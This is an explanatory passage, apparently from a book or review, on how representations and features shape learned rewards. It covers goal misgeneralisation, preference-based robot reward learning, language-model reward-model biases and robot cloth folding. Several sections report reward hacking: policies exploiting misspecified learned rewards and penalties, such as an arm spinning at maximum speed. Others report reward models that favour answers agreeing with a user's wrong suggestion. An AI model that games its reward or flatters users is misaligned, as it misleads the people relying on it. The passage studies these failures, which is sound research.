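The model also accounts for persistence. If the saliencies are equal and 1/τ = 1, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond values of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so a second stage of training, on red crosses, adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. It will choose a blue diamond over a blue cross even though crosses were its most recent goal. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking, in which a signal that already predicts food prevents the animal from learning about a new signal that appears alongside it.

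The fitted saliencies are more uneven. When the goal is a red cross, the shape gets about two thirds of the gain in value and the colour gets one third. When the goal is a red diamond, the colour gets 56%, because diamonds are less salient than crosses. This matches the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond, which favoured red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents and measured the gap between predicted and actual choices. The gap was 0.151 for their model and 0.368 for random guessing. Fitting a separate value for every feature of every agent, which takes 2,980 numbers and predicts nothing from training, only reduced the gap to 0.125. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage still did well on agents with two (0.185, against 0.378 for guessing). The model predicted the preferred object correctly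 about 88% of the time when "neither object" counted as a possible outcome, and 79% when it did not.

The order of the goals matters less than the case studies suggest, since a version of the model that ignores order was almost as accurate (0.153). Each agent also had only one random seed, and the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. The results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with goals that divide neatly into a colour and a shape. Within those limits, they show that the features salient to a network predictably affect the goal it learns.

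### A reward that passes its test and fails in use

In the maze and CoinRun experiments, the designers supplied the right reward. When a robot has to learn the reward from people's comparisons, the learned reward can itself depend on the wrong feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one task, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In the others, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

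The researchers generated trajectories with an expert policy that they made act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A program compared pairs of trajectories using the task's true reward, so the comparisons contained no human errors. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy for a million steps to maximise that reward. The network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on, plus distractors such as joint angles. The test accuracy below is for the largest set of comparisons.

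| Task | Test accuracy | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs of trajectories almost perfectly, but the policies trained on them were bad. Each learned reward scored its bad policy above the expert's, so poor policy training did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, for example, the learned reward was 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the expert's.

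The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, so the network learned a slight positive weight for it. This hardly affected the ranking of ordinary trajectories, where speeds were moderate. But a policy that maximises the learned reward can push the speed far beyond anything in the data, until even a tiny weight makes speed count for more than everything else. The problem did not show up in test accuracy because the test trajectories came from the same source as the training ones.

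In the feeding task, the harmful feature was relevant. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, whereas the true reward used the unsigned distance. The robot carried the spoon up to the person's mouth and sometimes past it, behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then removed the distractors from the reaching task, which drastically improved the policy. The more distractors they left in, the worse it did. This is good evidence that the representation was at fault, because the task and the method of collecting comparisons stayed the same. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where a relevant feature caused the problem. For scratching, performance became much better when they added a single feature for whether the robot had just scratched successfully. A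 scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network already received all the measurements needed to determine this, yet without the added feature, training failed even with more data, a larger network and no distractors.

Removing features can also make a learned reward fail. In separate runs of the feeding task, a learned reward that could observe the food led to 97% success, and one that could not led to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, but the reward learner needed this feature because the preferences depended on it.

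More data of the same kind helped a lot with feeding and very little with the other two tasks. In a simpler running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons and roughly right with 7,140. The researchers also collected new comparisons that included the robot's latest behaviour, adding ten trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the policies remained poor. A penalty for straying from the training data made things worse, because the algorithm exploited the penalty as well. The networks in these experiments were small, and the answers they learned from were simulated and free of errors. Real answers contain mistakes, and performance fell further when the researchers simulated a person whose answers were wrong about 3% of the time.

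### Where a language model's features come from

Companies that train chatbots often use a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. The usual design starts with a pretrained language model and adds a linear score on top:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and h is the embedding in the network's last hidden layer, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. The formula is the weighted sum of Abbeel and Ng with h in place of hand-chosen features. Training on people's comparisons normally adjusts both the weights w and the network that produces h.

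The way a reward model uses its embedding affects how well it generalises. A standard reward model computes a score directly from its embedding of a response. Any language model can also serve as an *implicit* reward model, which scores a response using the probabilities the model gives to its words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs with the same data, training loss and starting model. The implicit version relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often did worse, especially when the same content appeared in different words.

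A reward model's preferences also depend on the language model it is built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that reward models slightly favoured responses from the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they were trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on the language models Llama and Gemma had systematically different values after training on identical data.

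Most theory about reward learning assumes fixed features, so it cannot explain how a network comes to have the right ones. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a simple case. The input x is a list of d independent random numbers, and the reward depends on a single direction θ* through them:

r*(x) = σ*(θ*·x)

where σ* is a polynomial with an upper limit. The learner is a two-layer network that sees noisy rewards for random inputs. In the first stage, its neurons turn towards θ*, which is the hidden feature. In the second, it freezes them and fits a weighted sum of their outputs. Examples with high rewards count for more in both stages, and an example with reward y gets a weight of e^(y/β).

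This weighting can make a hidden feature much easier to find. Suppose σ*(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3. This reward has no linear, quadratic or cubic pattern along θ*, only a fourth-order one, and ordinary gradient steps need around d³ examples to find the feature. The exponential weighting brings in the square of the reward, which does have a quadratic pattern, so about d examples are enough (ignoring logarithmic factors). If β is too small, training concentrates on a few misleading examples, and if it is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the advantage disappears. Higuchi and colleagues prove that β only has to exceed a constant that does not grow with d. After the network has found the feature, the designer can use a lower temperature for the final policy.

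The analysis shows how a network can find one relevant feature among many irrelevant ones. But the irrelevant features in this model are independent of θ*, so none of them can serve as a proxy for it. In real preference data, good answers also tend to be long, polite and neatly formatted, so these features can serve as proxies for quality.

The chatbot also changes during training while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those it learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes feeding the chatbot's hidden states into the reward model, because in the chatbot's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. The method, R2M, uses an attention module to extract information from these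 states, mixes it with the reward model's embedding and computes the score from the result. The chatbot's states get more weight as training goes on. R2M updates only the attention module and the part that computes the score, so it needs little computation. On a standard dialogue benchmark it raised win rates by 5% to 8%, or by 3% to 6% after a correction for length.

However, R2M gets no new human judgements. Its new training pairs consist of the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the model scores long responses too highly, the longer response will often become the "preferred" one in the new pair. A richer embedding can help the reward model adapt as the chatbot changes, but the model cannot learn from it which of two correlated features people cared about.

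### Length, formatting and confidence

Reward models give credit to surface features. The benchmark RM-Bench includes hard comparisons in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to random guessing on these. Benchmarks can contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches text data for shortcuts. In RewardBench 2, the program found that length and formatting separated preferred from rejected answers in several categories, and that apologetic refusals were a very strong cue in the safety category.

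Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. For school mathematics questions, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480). An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data to remove that bias, more often preferred a wrong answer when the correct one was long. All five also gave hesitant answers lower scores, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

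Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases by editing the embedding. To find a direction for wordiness, they subtract the average embedding of concise answers from that of wordy ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector p. They then remove that direction from every embedding:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

On RewardBench 2, this edit reduced the correlation between length and reward in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits worked for hesitation and, in some models, for the order of the answers. Agreement with the user was harder to correct, because the edits that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The embedding apparently mixes the unwanted feature with useful information, so removing one direction cannot separate them.

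Removing the reward for one surface feature can also make training favour others that are correlated with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty on answer length. At the strongest penalty, its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, and reward models already favour confident answers.

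Lamparth and colleagues prove that successfully correcting a reward model's bias, overcorrecting it and replacing it with another bias can all produce identical results on a benchmark of fixed answers, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on the chatbot trained with the reward model. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a chatbot or select its responses, then measuring the quality and several surface features of those responses. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

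### Is more varied data the real cure?

In the maze example, adding a few blue crosses with a reward of 0 to the training data would solve the problem. If a cross is encoded as 2, the new examples require 2w_cross = 0, so w_cross is 0 and w_red is 1. Encoding it as 1 gives the same weights. The encoding no longer affects the learned goal, because the data fully determine the weights. On this view, researchers should collect better data instead of focusing on the representation.

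Experiments in CoinRun support this view. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But agents sometimes need more variety than this. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using its location as a guide until it could appear across quite a large region.

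These remedies worked because the researchers knew which features to separate and could easily separate them. If k features always occur together, at least k − 1 further kinds of example are needed to determine all the weights of a linear reward. The designer also has to think of these examples, and moving a coin in a game is easier than finding long, confident, well-formatted answers that are bad in every other way. Tien and colleagues' largest data set had 67 times as many comparisons as their smallest, but nearly all of its feeding trajectories still approached from the front.

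*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an attempt to correct a language-model reward model through its training data. Besides its hard comparisons, RM-Bench has easy ones, in which the better answer also has the more elaborate style. These are the percentages of comparisons that each version got right:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Corrected | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |
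| Corrected for length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The unchanged model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. The correction narrowed the gap between easy and hard, but it lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons more than it raised accuracy on the hard ones. Correcting for length alone just reversed the bias. A model that had learned to judge the content would do about equally well in all three columns.

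Varied data also cannot help if the representation makes the right objective too hard to find, as in the scratching task, or if it confuses two things, as pretrained embeddings can when things look alike or have similar descriptions. When data can separate the features, it is the more dependable remedy because it works with any encoding. A person who knows which features matter can also teach them to the robot directly, without waiting for examples that happen to separate them.

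## How did fluents let a robot fold clothes it had never seen?

A designer who already knows which features matter can build them into the robot. Folding laundry is a good test of how well this works, and Song-Chun Zhu and his collaborators published two attempts at it, in 2017 and 2020. In both, they tried to learn an objective from demonstrations on some garments and use it to fold others.

Cloth is hard to describe with numbers. Six numbers fix the pose of a rigid mug, three for location and three for orientation. A shirt can bend anywhere, so a computer model that tracks 1,000 points on its surface needs 3,000 numbers and is still only an approximation. The same number can also describe different parts of different garments. Point 412 may be on the cuff of one shirt and the hem of another, and the outline of a hoodie has a different number of edges from that of a T-shirt. A reward with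 one weight for each coordinate of the T-shirt can't be calculated for the hoodie.

### Learning why people fold

*Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics* (Shukla, He and colleagues, 2017) divides the problem into three parts: a utility function that explains why someone performs a sequence of actions, causal knowledge of how to achieve each sub-goal, and motor control of the robot's actuators.

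The utility comes from preferences that the demonstrators never have to state. As the review *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) explains, the system assumes that the goal state of a task has a higher utility than the initial state, and it learns by ranking pairs of states taken from images. If the utility is a weighted sum of fluents, each demonstration adds a requirement:

w·φ(s_end) > w·φ(s_start)

One video is consistent with many possible weights, and more videos narrow them down. But under the assumption, every change between start and end counts as progress. If the demonstrators always slide the finished shirt to the edge of the table, being near the edge will look like part of the goal.

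The robot gets its initial causal knowledge from the demonstrations and adds to it as it acts. For a shirt described by its width and height, this knowledge might include the rule that folding in the sleeves reduces the width without changing the height. To make the shirt narrower, the robot can then look for an action with that effect and leave the movement to the motor controller. In the experiments, a robot learned to fold T-shirts from visual demonstrations and proposed plans for articles of clothing it had never seen. In a UCLA dissertation, *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, a physical robot also learns folding from a few visual observations, and the same framework is used to learn a chatbot's dialogue policy from a few transcripts.

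### What carries over from one shirt to another

Suppose the robot watches someone fold a T-shirt and later has to fold a long-sleeved sweater. These invented measurements, in centimetres, give the width and height of each garment after every fold:

| State | T-shirt | Sweater |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80 × 70 | 150 × 65 |
| One sleeve in | 65 × 70 | 100 × 65 |
| Both sleeves in | 50 × 70 | 50 × 65 |
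| Folded in half | 50 × 35 | 50 × 33 |

Weights of −1 on width and −1 on height satisfy the requirement from the T-shirt, since the T-shirt's score rises from −150 to −85. With the same weights, the sweater's score rises at every fold, from −215 to −83. The robot needs no new demonstration, even though the flat sweater is much wider than anything it has seen.

Now suppose the representation is an image of the table in which each pixel records whether cloth covers that spot. The T-shirt lies between 0 and 80 cm from the left edge of the table, with its sleeves in the outer 15 cm on each side. From the demonstration, the robot learns that cloth should not cover the strips where the sleeves were, from 0 to 15 cm and from 65 to 80 cm. If the next shirt lies 15 cm further right, its body covers the second strip and its sleeves lie outside both strips. The learned utility then favours folding away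 part of the body and leaving the sleeves out.

A pixel-based utility could avoid this failure. A neural network trained on images of shirts in many positions could learn that position is irrelevant. With fluents, the robot doesn't have to learn this, but it still needs a way to find the shirt in the image and measure it.

Width and height are also too few fluents. A crumpled ball measuring 20 × 20 would score −40 and beat any neat fold. The robot can't learn to avoid this from the demonstrations, because nobody in them crumples a shirt, just as Alice's training maps contained no lava. A fluent for symmetry or straight edges would let the robot tell the ball from a folded shirt, though its objective would still have to favour the folded shirt.

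### Fluents that apply to any garment

Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, wanted fluents that would work for garments with different numbers of parts. Their system divides the image of a garment into layered polygons, each polygon into edges, and each edge into two vertices, its end points. Ten fluents describe these parts. Five cover the logo, the neck, the length of an edge, the distance between two vertices, and the distance from a vertex to an edge. The other five are relations: whether two edges are parallel, whether they are perpendicular, whether one lies on the other, whether a vertex lies on an edge, and whether a vertex lies inside a polygon.

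These fluents are *lifted*, meaning they apply to any object of the right kind. "Edge 4 is parallel to edge 9" describes one particular garment and is meaningless for a garment with eight edges, but the lifted version, parallel(e, e′), takes any two edges. To describe a whole garment with such relations, Xie and colleagues use a small formal language with expressions such as "all", "some", "the number of", "the largest" and "the average". It can produce concepts like "the number of pairs of parallel edges" or "the largest distance between two vertices", which have a value for every garment, however many edges it has. The largest distance between vertices also stays the same when someone turns the shirt on the table, unlike the shirt's width from left to right.

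### Why the order of the folds matters

People usually fold in the sleeves before they fold a shirt in half. A utility that considers only the final shape cannot capture this habit if both orders end in the same neat rectangle. Xie and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. A function g gives each state a number, and the score of a plan with m states is

τ = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ sgn(g(sₖ) − g(sⱼ))

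where the sum runs over all pairs in which sⱼ comes before sₖ. Each pair counts +1 if the later state has the higher number, −1 if it has the lower one and 0 if they tie. This is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. It equals 1 if g rises throughout the plan and −1 if it falls throughout.

The choice of concepts decides whether τ can favour the usual order. Let S be the number of sleeves folded in, and let H be 1 if the shirt is folded in half and 0 otherwise. If g just adds a score for S to a score for H, and every fold raises g when the sleeves come first, then every fold also raises it when they come last. Both orders get τ = 1. The robot needs a further concept that combines the two, X, which is 1 if the shirt is folded in half with a sleeve still out. With g = S + H − 3X, the two orders differ:

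| Order | Start | After fold 1 | After fold 2 | After fold 3 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeves first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sleeves last | 0 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0.33 |

For this reason the formal language lets one concept take others as its parts.

An ordinary reward that added up the values of g would also score the usual order higher here, by 6 to 0. The difference is that τ counts only the direction of each change. A good three-fold plan for a T-shirt and a good five-fold plan for a hoodie both score 1, while a sum would depend on the number of folds and the size of each improvement. The disadvantage is that τ cannot measure how much a plan achieves, so a plan that makes one slight improvement and then stops also scores 1.

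### How the robot learns the scores and the concepts

The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(λτ) times the chance that the world responds as the plan requires. This is the Boltzmann model with τ replacing total reward and λ replacing β. Xie and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least, given that τ should be close to 1. They call the method *maximum entropy inverse planning* (MEIP).

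To fit g, the robot alternates between planning and ranking. It starts with a rough g and searches for plans with a high τ using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. It then compares its plans with the demonstrations and adjusts g so that later states rank above earlier ones in the demonstrations, earlier states rank above later ones in its own plans, and demonstrated states rank above its own. A robot that has learned only "smaller is better" may fold a shirt in half first. People don't do this in the demonstrations, so the next adjustment lowers that plan's score, provided the two folding orders differ on some concept. The robot compares only states of the same garment, but all garments share one set of weights. Each concept contributes to g through a curve made of straight segments, so the best width can be a middle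 value.

A second procedure chooses the concepts. It sorts the candidates by the number of basic fluents they contain and discards any that never change during the demonstrations. Starting with the simplest, it adds whichever concept most increases the difference in τ between the demonstrations and the robot's plans. When the gain becomes too small, it moves on to more complex concepts. This keeps the objective simple, but the procedure can only choose concepts built from the designers' fluents and grammar.

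### Two tests without cloth

The first experiment changed the probabilities in a tiny world. An agent had to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and even the best first action led to a bad state with probability p. If the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.8, the penalty for a bad state must exceed 0.16 for the agent to behave correctly when p = 0.1, and 0.48 when p = 0.3. A learner that settled on a penalty of 0.3 would behave perfectly when p = 0.1 but badly when p = 0.3.

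Xie and colleagues compared MEIP with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that applies the Boltzmann model to summed rewards. Both agents learned at p = 0.1 and behaved perfectly at that value. At p = 0.3, the MEIP agent still behaved perfectly, but the other agent chose to go through a bad state. The methods hardly differed when p was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful when it was above 0.85. A summed reward could express the objective, since a penalty of 1 would have worked at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, but nothing in training at p = 0.1 required the standard method to learn a penalty that large.

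The second experiment used an imaginary ritual with three stages. The chief took all the torches from the first stage, one or three pieces of bamboo from the second and four pieces of clay from the third. Each stage held five torches, five pieces of bamboo and five pieces of clay in the demonstrations, and six of each in the test. Both methods found the right concepts and handled the extra objects. This is the paper's clearest evidence for lifted fluents, because the advantage did not depend on the learning method. "All the torches" and "five torches" described the same action in training, so the preference for "all" had to come from the concept language and the search through it.

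When the rules forced the agents through the stages in order, both had τ = 1. When the agents could enter the stages in any order, only the MEIP agent followed the chief's order, with τ = 0.96, meaning that about 98% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. Ordinary rewards could also express the order if a designer added the history of visits to the state, as with the waiting time of the office robot's mail.

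### Fifteen demonstrations of folding

In the third experiment, people folded a shirt or sweater in a simulator by drawing a line across it. The smaller part then flipped behind the larger one, and they could not undo a fold. They followed their own habits and idea of a good result. The robot learned from 15 complete folding sequences and then folded garments whose edges differed in number, position and direction from those in the demonstrations.

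Xie and colleagues call the transfer successful and illustrate it with pictures of the folded clothes. They give no success rate for folding and don't compare their method with any other, so the experiment cannot show how much the lifted fluents contributed. Some of the skill may have come from learning which folds were likely. The robot needed to learn this because there were too many possible folds to search, even after the researchers restricted them to a grid. It favoured folds similar to the demonstrated ones, and described each fold by an angle, a radius and a position on a grid fitted around the garment. Even with a poor utility function, a robot might do fairly well on another shirt by copying typical folds at typical positions.

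Xie and colleagues also made the robot's task easier by using the axioms of Euclidean geometry to choose the ten fluents, ignoring errors in perception and supplying a model of what each fold would do. In the simulator, every action produced a clean fold, so the robot never had to deal with a crumpled shirt or a missed grasp. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions might seem too strong, and say they made them to isolate the problem of learning the utility.

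### How robots learn to fold now

Recent systems learn much more of the task from data. For *SSFold* (2024), researchers collected 800 videos of people handling cloth over 21 hours. The older method used only 15 sequences, but it did not have to learn perception or movement, because the simulator already handled both. *BiFold* (Barbany, Colomé and Torras, 2025) trained a model that takes an image of the cloth and a written instruction, and predicts where each of two arms should pick the cloth up and put it down.

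*FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the missed and slipped grasps that the 2020 simulator left out. Its robot checks its grasps, returns to an earlier position after a failure and tries again somewhere else. In tests on 33 real garments from six categories, it folded them successfully 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method.

*ClothDojo* (2026) describes how vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, now pick up, flatten, fold and stack clothes on real robots. They start from human demonstrations, practise on their own and receive human corrections when they fail. They learn the order of the steps from this training, without a separate utility for it. *ClothDojo* also re-renders successful attempts with random appearances before training a model on the images, so varied data partly serves the purpose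 that fluents served for Xie and colleagues.

Named fluents have little visible role in these folding systems, but other robot planners still use them. In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot learn the symbols that describe a state, whereas Xie and colleagues had to write theirs by hand. The robot would learn these symbols together with the processes that change the state, including ones that continue without the robot, such as water heating up.

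## How can people teach a robot which features matter?

Xie and colleagues wrote their ten fluents by hand, which the owner of a household robot is unlikely to do. But she knows roughly what she looks for when she judges whether the robot is carrying her coffee safely, and she may be able to teach it these features separately from the task. Much of the research on how to do this comes from Andreea Bobu and her collaborators, and the studies share many tasks and assumptions.

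### A measure of alignment

In 2024, Bobu and colleagues proposed that a robot's representation is aligned with a person's if a simple translation can recover the person's representation from the robot's. Call the robot's representation φ_R and the person's φ_H. For the same sequence of states s, the robot receives observations o_R from its sensors and the person receives o_H through her eyes and ears. Their alignment is

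ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(Φ_R)

F is a matrix that turns the robot's numbers into estimates of the person's. The first term adds up the squared errors that remain with the best such matrix. In the second term, dim(Φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and λ is a penalty per number that the designer chooses. Higher values of ψ are better, and no representation can score above zero.

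Suppose the person considers only the mug's distance from the laptop, d, and its tilt, t. Assume that d and t are uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the score uses the average error instead of the sum. A robot that stores d + t and d − t can recover both features exactly, because half the sum of its two numbers is d and half their difference is t. Its score is −2λ. A robot that stores only d has no information about the tilt, so its best guess is 0 and it scores −1 − λ. A robot that stores d, t and 20 irrelevant numbers scores −22λ. With λ = 0.01, the scores are −0.02, −1.01 and −0.22, which is the ranking we want. With λ = 2, they are −4, −3 and −44, so the robot that stores only d scores highest even though it can't tell a level mug from a tilted one.

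A perfect translation also makes the person's objective realisable, if that objective is a weighted sum of her features:

w·φ_H = w·(Fᵀφ_R) = (Fw)·φ_R

The robot can then express her objective as a weighted sum of its own numbers, with weights Fw.

Bobu and colleagues derive the formula from four goals. A representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take people little time and effort to teach, and be explainable. The error term covers the first goal and the penalty on dimension covers the second. They restrict F to linear maps to limit the teaching effort, since a person would have to label far more examples to pin down a complicated translation. The formula has no term for explainability, which they argue takes little extra work because a robot that has learned F can label situations with its estimates of the person's features and show them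 to her. It still needs a way to present them that she understands.

The desiderata conflict in practice. Bobu and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and compared the main types of representation:

| Representation | Contains what matters to the person? | Size | Easy to recover her features? | Explainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors register it | Very large | No | No |
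| Set of named features | Some may be missing | One number per feature | Yes, if complete and small | Yes |
| Embedding learned without human labels | May contain the wrong things | Small | Only if it separates the right things | Perhaps to its designer |
| Embedding learned from human labels | More likely | Small | Only if nothing relevant is missing | Perhaps to its designer |
| Graph of objects and relations | Some may be missing | Links can grow with the square of the number of objects | Yes, if complete and small | Yes |

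Raw observations do badly on this measure even though they leave nothing out. The distance between a mug and a laptop, for example, is the square root of a sum of squares, and no linear map can compute it from their coordinates. The representations in the other rows do better only when someone puts in more work, by writing features, drawing graphs, labelling examples or designing a training task that happens to bring out the right information.

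The formula is more useful for comparing methods than for building a robot. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, and Bobu and colleagues say they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation problem. When researchers measure alignment in experiments, they usually decide in advance what φ_H is.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot that learns from a demonstration has to work out both which features matter and how to trade them off. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu et al., 2022), the person first teaches the robot each feature and then shows it how to combine them.

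To teach "closeness to the laptop", she holds the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot records the states along the way as a *feature trace*. It assumes the feature is strongest at the start and never increases along the trace, so she doesn't have to give it numbers, which people are bad at estimating. She repeats this a few times in different directions and from different heights.

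A trace of n + 1 states gives the robot n(n + 1)/2 ordered pairs, because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. The traces in the experiments had 31 states on average, so one trace yields 465 pairs. A neural network φ then learns to predict the order of each pair:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This applies the Bradley-Terry model to a single feature instead of the reward. Training minimises −log P over all the pairs. If the network gives both states the same value, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 0, P is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

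If the network learned only the order of states within each trace, its values could fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another. A second loss therefore trains it to predict 0.5 for each pair of starts and each pair of ends, which pushes all the starts towards one value and all the ends towards another. Ten traces of average length give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones, but these are less informative than 4,740 separate answers would be, because neighbouring states on a trace are nearly identical. If a trace starts where the feature is at only half its maximum strength, the person can give a percentage to indicate this.

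Finally, the robot scales the feature to a standard range and learns its weight. If it is learning a task from scratch, it repeats the process for every feature and fits the weights to a few demonstrations. If it already has some features and receives a push that none of them can explain, it asks for traces of the missing feature, then uses the push to update the weight.

Traces also cover places that a careful owner's demonstrations avoid, since every trace for the laptop feature starts directly over the keyboard.

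Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a seven-jointed arm with six features. An expert provided the traces, and the researchers compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states across the arm's whole reach. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and distance from the laptop. A feature for passing over or between two objects needed more traces and was still only roughly right. The network's inputs were the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. Spurious correlations between positions and orientations made training surprisingly difficult when the network received both, so for each feature the researchers gave it only the kind they knew was relevant, which left the robot less to learn.

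Next, 12 people who had not used FERL taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach.

The more important test is whether taught features lead to better rewards. In *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations without separate lessons on features. When the robot lacked one of the features it needed, FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than this method did, however much data each had. The neural network also did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. FERL kept its advantage even when it used the novices' features and the network used an expert's demonstrations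 on the real arm.

Results were more mixed when the robot started with no features. If the true reward depended only on height above the table, deep learning eventually found a good reward too. With two or three features, FERL did better when an expert had taught them. In the largest comparison, FERL had 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, or about 1,100 states, while deep learning had 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900. But when the robot had to combine several features taught by novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. This suggests that errors in separate features add up. It doesn't show that novices' features are useless, because the test favoured deep learning, which again had expert data from the real arm. The 2024 review similarly reports that good taught features had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, while noisy ones had about as much as raw observations.

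### Asking which behaviours are alike

FERL requires a person to split what she cares about into separate features and know how to demonstrate each one. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *SIRL* by asking about similarity. The robot shows her three trajectories, and she picks the two most alike. If she picks two that look quite different but both stay low and far from the laptop, her answer is evidence that height and distance from the laptop matter to her and the exact route doesn't.

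The robot turns each trajectory into an embedding and measures the squared distance D between embeddings. If she says that A and P are alike and N is the odd one out, the loss is

max(D(A, P) − D(A, N) + α, 0)

This *triplet loss* is zero when N is at least α farther from A than P is. Suppose α = 1. If A is 0.5 from P and 2 from N, the loss is zero. If A is 1.5 from P instead, the loss is 0.5, so training pulls A and P together and pushes N away. The robot also calculates the loss with A and P swapped. It then learns the reward as a function of the embedding, using her answers to ordinary questions about which of two trajectories she prefers.

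The simulations used a small grid world and a robot arm whose trajectories each consisted of 2,037 numbers. In both, simulated people judged similarity by four features. The researchers compared SIRL with an embedding trained to reconstruct trajectories, embeddings trained on the preferences of one or more simulated people, and a random network. They gave SIRL and the preference-trained embeddings the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000. With 1,000 answers, a linear map could recover the four features more accurately from SIRL's embedding than from any other, and rewards learned using it ranked new trajectories better. With only 100 answers in the arm task, SIRL's rewards were no better than those of the random network or the reconstruction embedding. The random network often beat the preference-trained embeddings, probably because they had learned features that only happened to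 correlate with the preferences in training.

In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm, and the researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. The embedding predicted the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, twice as well as a random network did. It also improved predictions of people's preferences by a statistically significant amount, but much less than in simulation. The gain was about the same for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training, so an embedding trained on some people's answers can apparently help predict other people's preferences.

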